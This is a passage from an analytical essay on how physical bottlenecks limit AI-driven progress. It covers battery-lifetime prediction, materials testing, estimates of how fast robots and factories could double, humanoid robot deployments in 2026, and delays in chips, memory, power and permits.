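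Another shortcut is to predict a battery cell's lifetime from its first weeks of use. In 2019 Kristen Severson, Peter Attia and their colleagues charged and discharged 124 commercial lithium-ion cells until they wore out, which took between 150 and 2,300 cycles. Their model predicted the cells' lifetimes with an average error of about 9%, using only data from the first 100 cycles, when most cells had hardly lost any capacity. It relied on small changes in the voltage as each cell discharged.

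A year later, Attia and colleagues used such predictions to search for a way to charge batteries quickly without wearing them out. Software chose which of 224 charging schedules to try next, and the team stopped each test early. AI shortened the physical testing to 16 days, from the more than 500 needed to test every schedule to the end, without speeding up any chemistry.

The model learned from cells of one commercial type, so a new battery chemistry may wear out in ways its training data doesn't cover. Researchers would have to run some of the new cells until they failed before they could trust early predictions for the rest. Batteries also age while standing idle, and rapid cycling reveals little about that. Still, battery researchers have a much easier task than drug developers, because worn-out cells are cheap and a team can collect a hundred complete lifetimes in a year or so.

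### Which stage limits which material

In DeBardeleben's imaginary search for a material, the limit was a shortage of instrument time. The real cases suggest that the limit is different for each kind of material.

| Kind of material | What mainly limits it now | What would show that the limit had moved |
|---|---|---|
| New crystals from databases | Predictions that ignore disorder and temperature, and doubtful identification | Most compounds on a list fixed in advance form as predicted, and outside experts agree on what they are |
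| Baked powders | Furnace time for each result, and furnace space for the total | Laboratories reach a target in far fewer rounds of baking than experts do |
| Nanocrystals made in droplets | Production in quantity | Recipes from the laboratory work in a factory with little change |
| Battery materials | Proof of a long life | Early predictions for a new chemistry match how long the cells later last |
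| Alloys for aircraft and power plants | Production batches and long tests under load | Regulators accept fewer or shorter tests, and parts fail no more often |

The entries for nanocrystals and alloys rest on less evidence than the others. For database crystals, 23 of 34 predictions fail checks that a computer can do before synthesis. The easiest improvement there is still in the cognitive work, so it would be premature to say that the laboratory is the limit.

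How soon a new material is adopted also depends on the consequences of failure. A chemical plant can try a new catalyst in one reactor and put the old one back if output falls, so the trial earns money while it supplies data. An airline can't test a new turbine blade this way. Better AI will therefore probably change catalysts, coatings and small batteries years before it changes the metal in aircraft engines, even if it designs all of them equally well.

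## Factories, robots and deployment

A shortage of laboratories, power stations or factories holds back progress only while people can't build more of them quickly. Building them now takes years, partly because every new plant needs trained workers. If robots could do that work, including making more robots, such shortages might last a few years instead of decades.

### Machines that build machines

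In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages in which this could happen. In the first, AI directs human workers, watching them through cameras and microphones and telling them how to do the job better. They estimate that this would roughly double each worker's output, that better management would triple the output of firms, and that former office workers would double the number of people doing manual work. Together, these gains would multiply today's physical output by about 12, which they round down to 10.

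That looks too high. Doubling the number of workers doubles output only if there are machines for them to use, and the best firms are often ahead partly because they have better equipment. Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving is more cautious in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts. He estimates that a factory at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average one, and that only about a third of the spread in productivity between factories comes from things AI could fix, such as poor management.

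In the second stage, robots replace the workers. A group of factories could together make all the parts and machines needed for more robots and factories, though no single robot would copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, with machines small enough to reproduce in days or weeks, which nobody has invented yet. Replacing workers with robots needs far less invention, and most of the argument is about how fast that could happen.

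Davidson and Hadshar expect physical growth to start later than growth in AI's cognitive abilities and to be slower. Much office work is recorded in documents that AI can learn from, whereas data on physical work is expensive to collect. A company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies at once, but it would need years to make millions of humanoid robots, even after perfecting the design. Davidson and Hadshar also estimate that robot technology doubles in efficiency every one to four years, compared with every year or less for AI algorithms.

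### How soon the robots could double

Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how long robots and factories would take to build an equivalent set of robots and factories. In both, they assume today's machinery and plenty of cheap AI to run it.

The first divides the value of American manufacturers' capital by the value of what they produce in a year. The post gives these figures for 2022 as $5.4 billion and $2.6 billion, but both should be in trillions. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes official data, puts the capital at $5.46 trillion, and FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series puts manufacturers' output, minus the materials they bought, at $2.68 trillion. The error doesn't affect the ratio, which implies that the factories would need about two years to produce their own value.

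The initial estimate of two years would rise to nearly four if robots cost as much as the people they replaced. Manufacturers paid their staff $1.25 trillion that year, according to FRED's *Compensation of employees* series, and the same spending on robots would leave only $1.43 trillion a year for new factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to be cheaper, and think that running factories day and night would more than cover the robots' cost. Doubling would also take less time because the official capital total includes software and past research, which robots wouldn't have to build again. The final estimate of a year or less depends on a further guess that superhuman AI management would cut the time by a factor of two to four.

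The second estimate is of how soon a robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three shifts a day and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months.

But that price holds only if the robot's maker can spread the cost of its factory over, say, ten years. To double the number of robots in one year, the maker would need new factories and would have to recover their cost within that year, which would make that part of the price ten times as high. The effect on the total price depends on the share that pays for factories, which Davidson and Hadshar don't give.

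| Share of the $100,000 that pays for factories | Time for a robot to repay its full cost |
|---|---|
| None | 5 months |
| 20% | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years |
| All of it | 2.0 years |

Their own initial range is one to two years, which fits. They then reduce it to about a year or less, because AI would also replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's price.

Growth would speed up as robots became cheaper to make. In other industries, costs have typically halved after production doubled one to five times. If halving costs took three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that would take three months each. The number of robots would then grow 512-fold in just over five years. If halving costs took five doublings, the same growth would take about seven years.

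### Counting the whole supply chain

Both estimates leave out the mines, power stations and railways that factories depend on. Binder includes them in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* by using US government input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He uses them to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself if machines did all the work. The table adds one complication at a time to this calculation and assumes that factories run around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance.

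| What the calculation includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computers | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.0 years |
| Time to build and deliver | 1.2 years |
| Some output going to consumers | 2.2 years |

Raw materials do little to slow growth, because mining is a small part of the economy. Oil is the exception, since cheap reserves would run out after the economy had grown about fourfold. With solar power and four hours of battery storage instead, the doubling time would be about 1.5 years, not counting construction delays. A commenter on the post objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply. Growth is also not very sensitive to the price of robots. Even if replacing workers cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the economy could double in a year and a half, again not counting the later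 complications.

Construction time matters more. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder assumes that buildings tie up resources for an average of six months before they are useful. If that delay were two years, the economy would still double about every year and a half.

A bottleneck inside an industry may not show up in the tables. For example, only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. A model that treats all machinery of a broad type as interchangeable will not show how long it would take to build a second supplier. Much of the knowledge that supplier would need is unwritten, as Timothy B. Lee argued about chip factories in general.

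The yearly doubling also applies to an economy that has already reorganised around growth, with machinery making up 17% of output, compared with about 1% now. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder estimates that overall production would take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and another two to double again. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, because robot makers would outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. Those early years matter a lot to whether AI will deliver a century of progress in a decade.

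The pace also depends on how much of the output owners reinvest. People now consume about four fifths of output. Binder calculates that an automated economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, and he expects competition between companies and countries to push reinvestment higher.

Many economists would dispute the starting point that machines can do all the work. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that tasks machines can't yet do will restrain growth for a long time. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This works if most people can learn the task, but not if it needs rare skills or takes just as long however many people do it.

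The economists Trammell and Korinek find that full automation of production would sharply raise growth even without automated research, whereas automating research alone might not. If they are right, large economic effects will depend more on capable robots than on AI scientists, though AI scientists might design those robots.

### A power supply that copies itself in weeks

Energy is the tightest limit in Binder's model. With today's solar panels, the power industry would take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself. In the fourth part of the series, Binder works out how quickly a power supply could grow if engineers designed it for fast growth.

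The main quantity is the energy payback time, how long a system takes to generate the energy needed to make it. Today's solar panels take about a year, largely because most of their material helps them survive 25 years outdoors. Binder's panels need to last only one year, so they can be much thinner and lighter. With batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, his system would generate the energy needed to make it in about ten days. Counting the factories that make it and the time to build them, the system could double in about 16 days. His other designs range from 9 to 23 days.

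This calculation estimates how fast a finished design could spread. It assumes decades of engineering advances but doesn't estimate how long they would take. The panels use perovskites, light-absorbing crystals that manufacturers don't yet make in this form on a large scale. Engineers would have to show that the panels last a year outdoors, which takes a year unless they have a faster test they trust. The design also needs caesium, and known reserves would run out before the system reached 100 terawatts, between five and six times the world's present energy use. Binder thinks a version without caesium should be possible.

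Other limits would also remain if energy were plentiful. In a version of the model without offices and other things that only human workers need, free energy shortens the economy's doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel then limit growth. Binder suspects that chips and robots could be even harder to produce quickly, because they have much longer supply chains.

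### What robots can do in 2026

All these estimates assume robots that can do almost any factory job, but today's robots can do only a few. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a Chinese car-parts workshop where 15 Kuavo humanoid robots load machines and move parts. They needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. They now succeed more than 98% of the time, but take 35 to 40 seconds per load, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker.

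The robot in Davidson and Hadshar's second estimate does the work of six people. A robot working three shifts at the Kuavo robots' speed would do the work of about 1.2 people. At the same American wage, that work would be worth $48,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would take about two years to pay for itself, not counting the cost of new factories. But the Kuavo robots logged only about 1,000 hours in their first year, which is 11% of the time if that figure is for each robot and less if it is a combined total. At their pace, a 2% failure rate would also mean about two failures an hour that someone has to deal with.

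Cheaper robots would pay for themselves sooner, and the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized model for around $13,500. City News Service expects Chinese shipments of humanoids to rise from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026. But most humanoids are still in laboratories and showrooms, according to *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026).

Factory projects are mostly trials. At BMW's plant in South Carolina, the robot Figure 02 spent 11 months placing parts in welding fixtures and helped build more than 30,000 cars, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials go well, according to *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026).

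Tesla has the most ambitious plan. In October 2026 it announced that production of its Optimus robot had begun in California, and *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that customers could receive some in 2027. Until then Tesla will use the robots internally for testing and data collection, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*. Tesla eventually wants to make 20,000 a week, or about a million a year. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, lists the obstacles: engineers still have to sort out about 10,000 parts and production details, they haven't solved the design of the hands, and China restricts exports of the rare-earth magnets the robots need.

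Tesla's trouble with robot hands is evidence against Binder's view that hardware isn't the bottleneck. He argues that robots lack a good enough controller, since people have long used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material and perform surgery. A factory could check this by having skilled people operate its humanoids remotely. If they worked at nearly normal speed, better AI would be enough. If they were slow too, engineers would need to build and test better robots.

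### Chips, memory and electricity

AI companies want chips, memory and electricity sooner than suppliers can provide them, so their demand is already testing how fast industry can respond to more spending. Construction has responded quickly. American investment in factory buildings rose from $82 billion in 2021 to $235 billion in 2024, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment* series, though part of the rise reflects higher prices. Investment then fell to $219 billion in 2025.

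New chip plants take years to affect supply. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began building its first large factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Once a plant is running, each silicon wafer spends about three months going through hundreds of steps. Chan and colleagues expect software to drive any sudden acceleration in AI, partly because companies can use better software almost immediately but have to wait years for better hardware.

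In the meantime, AI companies are getting much of their memory by outbidding phone and computer makers. The market research firm IDC says that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity, Android Authority reported in December 2026. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14%. Outbidding other buyers lets AI companies build out faster than the growth in memory production would allow, but they can't keep doing it once they are already buying most of the supply.

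Getting electricity can take even longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project finished in 2023 had taken nearly five years from its request for a grid connection to operation, compared with less than two in 2008. Companies can sometimes avoid the wait. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI set up a data centre in an empty Memphis factory in 122 days, partly by running mobile gas turbines on site. Residents and environmental groups then fought the company over the turbines' pollution and permits.

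Opposition like this has spread. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news site Capital B. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

### Physics, capital and permission

These delays have different causes, and more intelligence would help with some much more than others. Some are physical, because concrete needs time to harden and a wafer needs time in each machine. A company can shorten these only by finding a different material or process. Others come from a shortage of capital, such as memory plants or robots that could be built but haven't yet been built in sufficient numbers. Still others come from waiting for permission, through permits or votes.

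| Cause of delay | Kind of limit | What better AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening concrete, processing wafers | Physics | Find faster materials and processes, which then need testing |
| High defect rates in a new chip plant | Physics and know-how | Find the causes in fewer trial runs |
| Too few memory plants, transformers or robots | Capital | Get more from existing plants and plan new ones better |
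| Waiting for a grid connection | Permission and capital | Finish the engineering studies sooner, though crews still have to build the lines |
| Permits and local votes | Permission | Design sites that use less water and pollute less |

Limits of capital are probably the easiest to overcome, because high prices give companies a reason to build. Some also look more physical than they are. Binder points out that buyers wait several years for transformers and turbines because of the queue, not because each one takes that long to make. More factories would shorten the wait without any new science.

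Permission is harder to predict. One of Binder's faster scenarios assumes that advanced AI removes all regulatory delay but, as DeBardeleben argued about research, reasoning can't supply the authority to approve a project. Binder also argues that if one state or country refuses robots, the builders will go to another, which will grow rich and powerful as a result. This is a good argument that a worldwide ban would be hard to maintain, but it is less relevant to the next few years, when a company may lose time trying several towns before one accepts its data centre.

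Even very fast industrial growth would increase the number of experiments researchers could run much more than it would shorten each one. Robots could build a thousand more laboratories, but that wouldn't shorten a furnace cycle or a patient's follow-up.

Deployment can also favour harmful inventions over useful ones. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI might make both quicker to design, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. If those physical steps stay slow, they will delay the vaccine more than the virus.
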